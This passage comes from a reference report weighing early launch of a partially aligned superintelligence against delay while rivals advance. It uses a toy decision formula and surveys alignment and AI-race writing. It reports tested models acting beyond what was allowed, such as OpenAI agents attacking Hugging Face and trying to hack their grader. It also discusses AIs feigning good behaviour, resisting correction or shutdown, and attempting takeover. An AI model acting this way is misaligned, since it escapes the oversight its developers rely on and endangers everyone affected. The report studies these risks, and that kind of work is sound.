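# Launching a Partially Aligned Superintelligence Early, or Delaying While Rivals Advance: Which Risk Is Worse

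## The choice and how its two risks can be compared

The AI deployment problem is when a developer should put a very powerful and possibly dangerous AI system to use, given that others are building similar ones. In the hardest case, a company has a superintelligent system that its engineers think will probably do what they intend, but if they are wrong, the result may be impossible to undo. A few more months of work would lower the danger, but the nearest rival is only months behind and may be careless or hostile. The philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Racing through a minefield* that moving too fast could cause a catastrophe, while moving too slowly could leave someone less cautious to cause it.

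Companies already face milder versions of the choice. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which Amodei (2026) announced the delay, rejects a general pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Postponing a training run is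 a much smaller step than holding back a finished superintelligence, but it involves the same trade-off between taking time for safety and letting others get there first.

### Terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities and can bring revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on whether countries might prefer a moratorium to a race, uses the term for AI that performs far above humans in virtually all economically relevant domains. In this report, it means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The exact wording makes little difference to the choice. The choice is grave because people may not be able to outwit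 or switch off such a system once it works against them.

An aligned system reliably pursues what its developers or humanity intend, including in situations it did not meet in training. What developers intend can differ from what humanity intends. If a dictator develops a system that faithfully carries out his wishes, the system is aligned with its developer, but most of humanity might regret that it exists.

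Launch is the point at which a system gets enough freedom and reach that its mistakes may no longer be correctable. A system that runs inside a laboratory with network access and weak supervision may reach that point before any product release, while a chatbot that millions of people use under tight limits may not have reached it. A launch can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Daily Sabah notes that since July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported models under test that took actions their developers had not planned or had prohibited. Some of the models reached the internet and broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. A similar accident with a far more capable system could amount to a launch.

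Delay is time a developer deliberately adds before launch, by slowing development or holding back a finished system. The lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, and it limits how long the front-runner can delay without much risk of launching second.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The latter includes futures where people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of AI causing destruction, including extinction, would not be very small once developers build superintelligence.

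### Three senses of "partially aligned"

People who speak of launching a partially aligned system can mean quite different things by it.

A system may have some of the intended aims and lack others. For example, it might protect human life and health in every situation but give no weight to people's freedom to run their own affairs. It would behave consistently and pass tests for the aims it has, so its developers would find the gap only if they thought to look for it. Some such gaps might be tolerable, but a few might lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

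Or the system may have good aims, or at least behave well, only in some situations. Developers can train and test a system only in situations they can stage, and it is very hard to stage one in which the system really could escape correction, as it could after launch. Good conduct before launch is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct afterward than it looks. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents, in a test of their hacking skills, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as going after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the grader that scored their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic harm. If he is right, the danger of a launch depends on how capable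 the system is as well as on how misaligned it is.

In the remaining sense, partial alignment describes the developer's knowledge. The system is either aligned or not, but nobody can tell which. "70 per cent aligned" then describes the evidence, and the system itself may be entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this situation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The decision-maker starts with seven possible values for the chance of catastrophe, between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. As safety work proceeds, the developer runs tests, and the system fails each one with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment. A system with a 95 per cent risk therefore fails nearly every test. A system with a 20 per cent risk passes four out of five on average, so it is hard to tell from one with a 10 per cent risk. The tests can identify extremely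 risky systems, but they leave the developer unsure about less risky ones that are still dangerous.

The distinction matters because delay helps with each problem in a different way. If the system lacks an aim it should have, the developer can use the time to notice the gap and retrain the system. If it behaves well only in some situations, the developer can train it in more of them or restrict it to those where it is reliable. If the developer doesn't know how well aligned the system is, delay can help even if nobody changes the system, because a few more tests may show that the developer should discard it.

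A decision about launch requires combining all of this into one estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That differs from the chance that the system is misaligned because, as Bostrom points out, it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Counting a permanent loss of humanity's potential as a catastrophe, as this report does, narrows the gap between the two probabilities but does not eliminate it.

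### Launch as a single moment

Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch date, only a continuous series of advances, deployments and steps of integration into the economy. He still models the launch as a single event because this makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he expects the main considerations to carry over to messier cases.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a gradual version of the choice, in which the leading firm continually decides how much risk to take instead of picking a launch date. Two firms each choose a speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (racing at full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that neither firm can change. The distance between the more capable firm and the threshold measures how far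 the technology has outpaced safety. In one pattern of play the paper studies, the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up.

Treating the decision as a single moment preserves what makes it hard: safety work lowers the danger over time, the rival gains ground meanwhile, and launching cannot be undone. It leaves out the middle options, in which a developer gives a system a limited job, watches it, and withdraws it if it misbehaves. This omission matters less than it seems, because a developer that can still withdraw the system has not launched it in the sense defined above. A harder problem is that the developer may not know when it has lost the ability to withdraw the system.

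### Putting both risks on one scale

One danger is a machine that escapes control, and the other may be a hostile government whose machine works perfectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that misaligned superintelligence could end in human extinction. It also reports the fear of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence could enable enduring totalitarian rule. Though these dangers differ in kind, a simple calculation can include both if it separates the chance that a launch fails from the value of a launch that succeeds.

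The formula that follows, with all the numbers in it, is an illustration made for this reference. None of the numbers is an estimate for a real system. It needs five quantities:

- p0, the chance of catastrophe if the company launches now
- p1, the chance of catastrophe if the company launches after the delay
- q, the overtaking probability, which is the chance that a rival launches first during the delay
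- r, the chance that the rival's launch is catastrophic
- e, the enmity, which is how much worse a rival's successful launch is than the company's own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe)

Let the company's own success be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is then worth 1 − e.

If the company launches now, it succeeds with probability 1 − p0, so launching now is worth 1 − p0.

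If it delays, one of two things happens. With probability 1 − q no rival gets ahead, the company launches its improved system, and it succeeds with probability 1 − p1. With probability q the rival launches first. That launch succeeds with probability 1 − r, and the success is worth 1 − e. Delaying is therefore worth

(1 − q)(1 − p1) + q(1 − r)(1 − e).

To find the overtaking probability at which the company should be indifferent, set the two values equal and collect the terms in q:

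1 − p0 = (1 − p1) − q[(1 − p1) − (1 − r)(1 − e)]

q* = (p0 − p1) / [(1 − p1) − (1 − r)(1 − e)]

If the denominator is positive, delaying is better when q is below q*, and launching now is better when q is above it. The numerator is the safety gained by delaying. The denominator is the loss if the rival launches first, which is the value of the company's own delayed launch minus the value of the rival's launch. If the denominator is zero or negative, the rival's launch is at least as good as the company's delayed launch, so being overtaken causes no loss and any delay that improves safety is worthwhile.

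Suppose that launching now carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe (p0 = 0.30), that delaying would cut this to 10 per cent (p1 = 0.10), and that the rival's launch would carry a 40 per cent chance (r = 0.40). The break-even chance of being overtaken is then 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67, if the rival's success would be no worse than the company's own (e = 0). It is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33, if that success would be half as bad as a catastrophe (e = 0.5), and 0.20 / 0.90, or 0.22, if it would be fully as bad (e = 1). Launching now is worth 0.70 whatever the value of e. If the chance of being overtaken is 40 per cent, delaying is worth 0.78 when e = 0, 0.66 when e = 0.5 and 0.54 when e = 1. Two people who agree on all the probabilities can therefore disagree about whether to launch because they disagree about how bad the rival's success would be.

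Setting e = 0 means counting only catastrophe, so the better choice is the one that makes catastrophe less likely, no matter whose system causes it. In the example, the total chance of catastrophe is 22 per cent with delay and 30 per cent without. When e = 0 and r is no higher than p0, either q* is at least 1 or its denominator is not positive, so delay is never the worse choice, even if the rival is certain to overtake. A company that cares only about avoiding catastrophe therefore cannot justify launching early just because it is in a race; it must also believe that the rival's launch would be more dangerous than its own launch today.

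Other inputs move the break-even point a good deal:

| Case | p0 | p1 | r | q* if e = 0 | q* if e = 0.5 | q* if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Delay buys little safety | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Reckless rival | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Every launch is very dangerous | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

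A reckless rival's hostility hardly matters, because it would affect people only if the rival's launch succeeded, and that launch will almost certainly fail. In the bottom row, the delay removes only five percentage points of risk, as it does in the second row, but it justifies a much larger chance of being overtaken because it doubles the company's chance of success, from 5 to 10 per cent. Someone who is very pessimistic about alignment can therefore favour delay even if they expect it to achieve little.

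### What the formula assumes

Setting the value of launching now at 1 − p0 assumes that a successful launch ends the danger from the rival. If the rival could still launch a badly misaligned system a few months later and wreck everything, launching now would be worth less. Amodei gives some support for the assumption when he writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. But even these defences could fail, so the formula somewhat overstates the value of launching early.

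It also treats the delay as one fixed block of time. In practice, a longer delay lowers p1 but raises q, so the best length may lie between no delay and the long delay in the example. With r = 0.40 and e = 0.5 as before, suppose a short delay would cut the company's risk from 30 to 20 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of being overtaken. It would be worth 0.75, compared with 0.70 for launching at once and 0.66 for the longer delay, which has a 40 per cent chance of being overtaken. An argument against a long delay therefore doesn't justify launching at once. A developer can also adjust the delay as it goes. Anthropic has said that it will extend its six weeks if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

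The formula leaves out ordinary deaths and other dangers during the wait. These matter a great deal to Bostrom, who likens launch to risky surgery on a patient who is already dying. The rival also affects the result only through the product (1 − r)(1 − e), so a careless ally with r = 0.8 and e = 0 gives the same break-even point, 0.29, as a careful tyranny with r = 0.2 and e = 0.75. The sensible response to each would differ, because sharing better safety methods would make the ally's launch less dangerous but would mostly help the tyranny succeed.

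Amodei has a more basic objection to this kind of reasoning. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is fair, and the formula can account for it if p0 and p1 describe a particular developer following a particular plan. Developers and governments can then try to change several of the inputs. For instance, a company that uses a delay to secure its weights against theft may lower q as well as p1, since a rival that cannot steal the model takes longer to catch up.

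### Where the positions disagree

Most of the disagreement about early launch and delay concerns these five quantities. For example, Amodei and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagree about p1. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment. In his later essay, he says that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He also considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate. On Mowshowitz's view, a company that does everything Amodei recommends could still have a high p1.

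Others want to change q, the probability of being overtaken, instead of guessing it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban that bound every developer in the world would reduce q to zero, but an American law alone would leave foreign rivals free to go ahead. The bill would also make the ban on superintelligence permanent. The formula does not include the option of never launching, because it only compares launching now with launching later.

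People agree even less about r and e, and a developer is poorly placed to judge either. It has strong motives to believe that its own system is safer than the rival's and that its own success would be better for the world. Either belief, true or not, lowers the break-even point and makes an early launch look more reasonable.

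## The case that launching with incomplete alignment is the worse risk

The firmest opponents of early launch argue that a system with most of the right aims can produce an outcome about as bad as a system with none, and that people will probably be unable to correct a superintelligence once it starts to go wrong. If both claims are true and nobody yet knows how to align such a system, it hardly matters who launches it. A company that launches early because it trusts itself more than its rival is assuming that its own launch has a decent chance of going well, which these opponents deny.

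### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in detail. He asks readers to imagine a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might pursue the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they are about anything real, so it could feel that it had helped a friend who didn't exist. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, because it places no value on conscious experience, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this case is possible. Nobody has to suffer in these futures, but they count as existential catastrophes because humanity would have lost most of its potential.

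Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. He doesn't insist that the future look human, and would be happy with strange beings pursuing pleasures he can't imagine, but he thinks such a future will come about only if something with the power to shape it wants it to.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might repeat the same thing endlessly without finding it pointless, because boredom is a quirk evolution happened to give humans. He thinks most possible optimisers would explore only while exploring was useful, and then repeat the best option they had found. In the essay, he mostly states this view without proving it, and he admits that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

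*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more exact version of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

A toy example with two attributes, a and b, shows what goes wrong. Let a + b = 1, let the true value of the world be ln a + ln b, and suppose the system maximises only a. The true value is −2.41 at a = 0.1 and rises to its maximum of −1.39 at a = 0.5. It then falls back to −2.41 at a = 0.9 and to −4.62 at a = 0.99, and it keeps falling without limit as a approaches 1. The early gains are real because a is scarce at the start. At a = 0.1, a little more a is worth about nine times as much as the b it replaces, but at a = 0.9 it is worth only about a ninth as much. A developer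 who watches only the first half of this process sees the world improve and has no reason to suspect that the system's objective is missing anything.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens much more generally. For any level of true value, however low, a system that fully optimises the incomplete objective will end up below it if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designer included and however the system optimises. As long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the system can trade it for a little more of something that raises its score.

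The theorem has two main conditions. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad (formally, the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as a given level is compact). This fails if enough of one attribute can always make up for the loss of another. If the true value in the example were simply a + b, shifting everything to a would lose no value. The other condition is that no lower limit protects the omitted attribute. If something kept b from falling below 0.2, the system would stop at a = 0.8, where the true value is −1.83, still better than at the start.

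Both conditions seem plausible for much of what people care about. Few would accept unlimited entertainment in exchange for all their freedom, and freedom can fall very far. The assumption that the system optimises completely is more doubtful. A system that does a limited job and stops might never reach the harmful part of the curve, but a developer cannot learn from the theorem where that part begins.

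Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score the system only on revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers pick.

### How much a wrong weight matters

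The theorem concerns values that are missing entirely. *On the fragility of values*, a reply to Yudkowsky's thesis, argues that a system that maximised people's true values plus something else would still produce a good world. On this view, values are fragile while someone tries to define them but fairly robust once a system has them.

The toy example partly supports this. Suppose the system maximises ln a + w ln b, where w is the weight it gives to b. The correct weight is 1.

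| Weight on b (w) | Share that goes to b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −2.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.63 |
| 0 | approaches 0 | falls without limit |

Halving the weight on b makes the outcome only slightly worse. With a tenth of the proper weight, the outcome is slightly worse than the starting point of −2.41, and with a hundredth it is about as bad as if the system had ignored b and stopped at a = 0.99. A system can therefore be somewhat wrong about how much people value something without doing much harm, but not if it treats that thing as nearly worthless.

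Many people think current training makes near-total omissions unlikely. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of boredom, friendship and the wish to live in the real world, so a model might pick up values that no designer would have thought to list. If so, a designer who writes down two attributes out of four is a poor analogy for how developers build AI.

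This reply works only if a system acts on the values it has learned to describe. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, grants that a superintelligence would understand people well but argues that the problem is its preferences. A con artist can likewise understand what his victims want without caring whether they get it. The reply also covers only systems that are partially aligned because they lack some of the right aims. It doesn't address a system that acts on good values only under supervision, and it doesn't help a developer find out which kind of system it has.

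Another objection is that the fragility argument proves too much. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Stated this generally, the claim seems to apply to people too. Two decent people rarely have exactly the same values, so a system that pursued one person's values to the limit might ruin the future by the other's standards. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has a reason to doubt that small differences are so dangerous, while anyone who accepts it should also worry about a system perfectly aligned with its developer.

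### Correction as the remedy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies that could still make an incomplete objective useful. One is to make the system leave the attributes outside its objective unchanged, so that any rise in its score would be a rise in true value. They concede that this is hard to do, because there are presumably a great many such attributes and nobody has a list of them.

Their other remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at fixed intervals and either give the system a new objective or turn it off. In the toy example, stopping the system at a = 0.5 would get the best possible outcome from a system whose objective ignores b.

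Correction does not work with every system. If the system might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that everything it takes from the omitted attributes goes into the ones it is trying to increase. The person can then guarantee some improvement by always telling the system to pursue the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react. If it went from a = 0.4 to a = 0.99 between two inspections, it would pass the best point before anyone could stop it. With both remedies in place, the model eventually reaches the best possible state.

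All of this requires that the system let people change its objective, and they may lose that ability at launch. A system with a missing value could therefore be very useful before launch and ruinous afterward, even if its aims stay the same.

### The single attempt

If a system wants only *a*, it will get less of *a* if people switch it off at *a* = 0.5 or tell it to pursue *b*. It therefore has a reason to stop them, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive, and a reason to behave well until it can.

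Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, build much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this problem. In the book's online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist attempts to align it. Developers have to do their alignment work before that point, but it has to hold afterward, when a failed test would kill everyone.

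They compare this to choosing a dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a small town. If he abuses his position, the townspeople can beat him up and deny him the real job, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers might try to get around this by convincing a weaker AI that it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick is not the one that matters. Being told it has a weapon is also different from having built the weapon and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead try to read a system's internal states. But to apply what they learned to a smarter successor, they would need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory under the conditions that matter. Letting several superintelligences police one another doesn't help either,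 because people would have only one chance to find out whether this worked.

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky uses the Viking 1 lander to show how a plan for correcting mistakes can fail. NASA's engineers could not repair the lander by hand once it was on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A developer that counts on retraining or shutting down a superintelligence takes the same kind of risk, and the system may also be trying to make the correction fail.

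### What developers can learn beforehand

An earlier Carlsmith essay, *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), examines the idea that we get only one try at AI alignment. Carlsmith ties this idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He points out that people can still learn from failures that are not existential, for instance by catching AIs that attempt a takeover. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one.

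The alignment researcher Sam Marks defends a similar view in the discussion below *Irretrievability*. He thinks each new level of capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, but that work with weaker AIs can reduce it substantially. Developers can study alignment in them, use them to do safety research, and make the world harder to attack before stronger systems arrive.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will learn enough from weaker systems, though he doesn't deny that they learn from them. His example is Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, despite earlier missions, tests on the ground and an excellent understanding of the physics. AI developers understand what happens inside their systems far less well than NASA understood that physics. Another commenter objects that this is a disagreement about quantities, which the essay's examples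 cannot settle. That seems right, because the lost probe and the moon landing show only that careful preparation can fail or succeed, which doesn't help a developer much in estimating p0.

Failed takeovers might provide some useful evidence. A comment below *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. A failed attempt would warn people, but as the commenter adds, people would still face new conditions once an AI could take over with 95 per cent confidence.

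A broader hope is that deployment will be gradual, so people can repair faults as they appear. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, considers this the sceptics' best response. Societies usually let people innovate and then deal with the problems, as they did with the ozone hole. Nielsen, himself worried about superintelligence, expects this approach to work well in the short term. Beyond that, he argues, it depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. A critic commenting on *The Problem*, a MIRI essay, thinks that about three years of work with near-human systems would make it much more complicated to judge whether a takeover is likely.

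Gradual repair helps most when a system behaves well only in some situations, because each new setting may expose a fault while people can still fix it. It also gives developers more evidence about a system they are unsure of. But it works only if faults appear before the system can resist repair. If a system behaves well only because it cannot yet win a conflict with people, deployment may not expose the problem before it can, however long that deployment lasts.

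Even if gradual repair works, that is a weak reason to launch early. A developer that relies on repair should keep its systems correctable for longer, which usually means delaying the launch.

### Systems that help with their own repair

In *Corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) makes a more ambitious reply. He thinks developers can build AIs that don't resist correction at all. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control.

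Christiano proposes building a system that acts on what its overseer wants in the short term, which includes being able to correct it. Such a system turns off when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to. It doesn't need to know everything the overseer values, since it is fairly easy to predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want an AI to lie to them. More capable systems should be better at these predictions.

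Christiano also expects corrigibility to grow. An ordinary AI with slightly wrong preferences will tend to build successors that share them, so the error persists or gets worse. A corrigible AI will try to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want its understanding of them improved. Christiano pictures developers aiming for a broad basin of starting points that all lead toward acceptable behaviour, rather than a narrow target.

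If he is right, partial alignment is much less dangerous than the fragility argument implies. The AI can be wrong about boredom or art, as long as it wants people to find and fix the mistake. That willingness to be corrected is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy most needs. In the toy example, the AI would warn people that b was running out if it could tell that they might care about b. It would also change its aim when they asked.

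However, Christiano distinguishes an AI that wants to be correctable for the overseer's sake from one that accepts correction only because doing so serves its long-term goals. If those goals differ even slightly from the overseer's, the two become adversaries and the AI is no longer corrigible. So the reply covers only the first kind of AI, not every system with roughly the right values, and a developer would have to know that it had built that kind.

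Christiano's argument also applies mainly to situations like those in training. He says that learned corrigibility may fail to hold up elsewhere and cannot by itself protect against such failures. His argument therefore answers the worry about missing aims much better than the worry about good behaviour that breaks down in new situations. Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that an AI which seems corrigible while it is less capable than humans might behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano doubts this, because he expects corrigibility to be part of how the system reasons rather than a rule that it stops to examine. Neither of them could test the claim on a superintelligence, so a narrower version of the argument about the single attempt still applies. Developers would have to get corrigibility right the first time, even if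 they did not have to get all human values right.

The researcher Max Harms wants the AI race stopped, but in an interview with Robert Wiblin he proposes training an AI to be corrigible and nothing else. He considers this a high-risk way to improve humanity's chances if companies go ahead regardless. His proposal is a reason to build a different kind of system, and gives little support to launching one whose corrigibility is uncertain.

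### When it does not matter who launches

In a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques. Their claim covers a careful company as well as a hostile government.

In the break-even formula, this means p0, p1 and r all approach 1. The values of launching now and of delaying then both approach zero, whatever q and e are. The break-even probability q* takes the indeterminate form 0/0, so it has no fixed limit and depends on how small the remaining chances of success are relative to one another.

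Suppose p0 = 0.99, p1 = 0.98, r = 0.99 and q = 0.4. Launching now is worth 0.010. Delaying is worth 0.016 if the rival's success would be as good as the company's own, and 0.012 if it would be as bad as a catastrophe. Delaying is better in both cases, but only by a tiny amount. If the delay did not improve safety, so that p1 stayed at 0.99, launching now would be better by 0.004 when e = 1.

Near-certain failure therefore makes winning the race almost worthless, but it does not by itself make delay better than launching now. A halt by every developer could achieve much more than either option. If it eventually brought the risk down to 30 per cent, a launch would be worth 0.70. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to back away from superintelligence altogether.

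Their conclusion depends heavily on how close failure is to certain. In his review of the book, Mowshowitz accepts its thesis but adds a "probably" before "dies", which makes a substantial difference in the formula. With p0 = 0.80, p1 = 0.70, r = 0.80 and q = 0.4, launching now is worth 0.20, while delaying is worth 0.26 if e = 0 but only 0.18 if e = 1. Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone may therefore still have to consider who launches it.

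It is still unclear how likely failure is. According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. p0 falls if alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and also if a misaligned AI might fail to take over. Developments before the first superhuman system could change every term in the formula, including the rival's r. A careful developer may be able to use that period to make its own launch safer than a reckless rival's, in which case it matters again who launches.

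## The case that delay is the worse risk because rivals move first

If it matters who launches, waiting is also dangerous. People who want to move early usually believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one developer does. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin finds a "collective fatalism" about this in the AI industry. Martin, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who used to work on national security at the US Treasury, describes it as the belief that if people can invent a technology, someone eventually will.

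Opponents of delay also argue that the first builder may gain decisive power. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), a forum post that opposes building such systems, says that even human-level AI could give a country an almost entirely robotic army and perhaps a defence that could stop a nuclear strike. Whoever creates something more powerful might decide what the world becomes. If so, a careful developer that holds back only leaves that power to someone else. Careful developers are also the most likely to hold back, so whoever takes their place will probably be worse.

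This argument, however, depends on q, the chance that a rival launches during the delay. If the nearest rival needs another five years, a developer can spend six months on safety with little risk that the rival launches first, even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence eventually.

### Careless rivals and hostile rivals

A rival's launch could be bad because the rival is careless and its system is likely to escape control, in which case r in the formula is high. Or the system could work perfectly and the rival could use it to rule everyone else, in which case e is high. These two worries need different evidence, though people often conflate them. A rival's safety record is evidence about r, while its political aims and the checks on its power are evidence about e.

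Either worry can justify launching now only if the rival's launch would be worth less than the company's own launch today:

(1 − r)(1 − e) < 1 − p0

If this condition fails, delay is at least as good as launching now, even if the rival is certain to overtake. Suppose p0 = 0.30 and the rival is hostile but more careful than the company, with r = 0.20. The condition then holds only if e is above 0.125. So when both systems are fairly safe, even mild hostility can be enough to meet it.

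### Caution and competition

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky describes two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific research. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing this AI too fast or too recklessly, so people should care most about how and when it arrives. In the "competition" frame, they should care most about which governments and companies benefit first from the resulting burst of new technology.

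Within the caution frame, Karnofsky ranks several ways the transition could go. Misaligned AI is the worst. The second worst is a world in which several groups have very advanced technology and rush to outgrow or attack one another because each fears that another will entrench itself forever. It would be better if countries negotiated, and best if they put off irreversible steps until people had decided together what future they wanted. On this ranking, a race can end badly even if all the AI systems are aligned.

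People who hold the two frames often favour opposite actions. Karnofsky takes both seriously but worries that people will favour competition for bad reasons. Helping the good side win is more exciting than helping everyone avoid an accident, people tend to be overconfident about which side is good, and speeding up a favoured company's work can be lucrative.

Karnofsky treats the difficulty of alignment as a key open question in choosing between the frames. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

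The break-even chance of being overtaken depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Suppose a rival's success would be half as bad as a catastrophe (e = 0.5). If alignment is easy, with p0 = 0.02, p1 = 0.01 and r = 0.03, launching now is better once the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 2 per cent. If alignment is very hard, as in the earlier case where every launch is very dangerous, that chance has to exceed 67 per cent. Two people who agree about how hostile a rival is can therefore disagree about whether to race it because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

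### Containing the incautious

In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky applies this to a developer on the verge of building dangerous AI. He hopes cautious developers will together be strong enough to stop incautious ones from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop those systems from causing a catastrophe. This would probably require powerful AI. If every cautious developer gave up, the incautious ones would end up with the stronger systems.

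Safe AI could help contain dangerous systems by finding and patching security holes before those systems exploited them. Competition from equally capable safe systems would also make it harder for a misaligned one to make money or win allies. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to wait until a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then deploy it urgently.

This careful form of the argument doesn't support launching a system that has a good chance of failing, since a system that escapes control will not contain anyone else's. Karnofsky also wants developers to look for ways out of the race, such as deals or even mergers between companies, and to protect their model weights from theft. He hopes states will eventually monitor for dangerous projects and stop them. He thinks it could be crucial for developers to be willing to lower their own chances of winning if this improves the odds for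 everyone.

### The race with China

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes both versions of the argument about the Chinese Communist Party. The case for a high e is mainly about repression and military power. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punish dissent, which has limited how far they could go. Powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. It also says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

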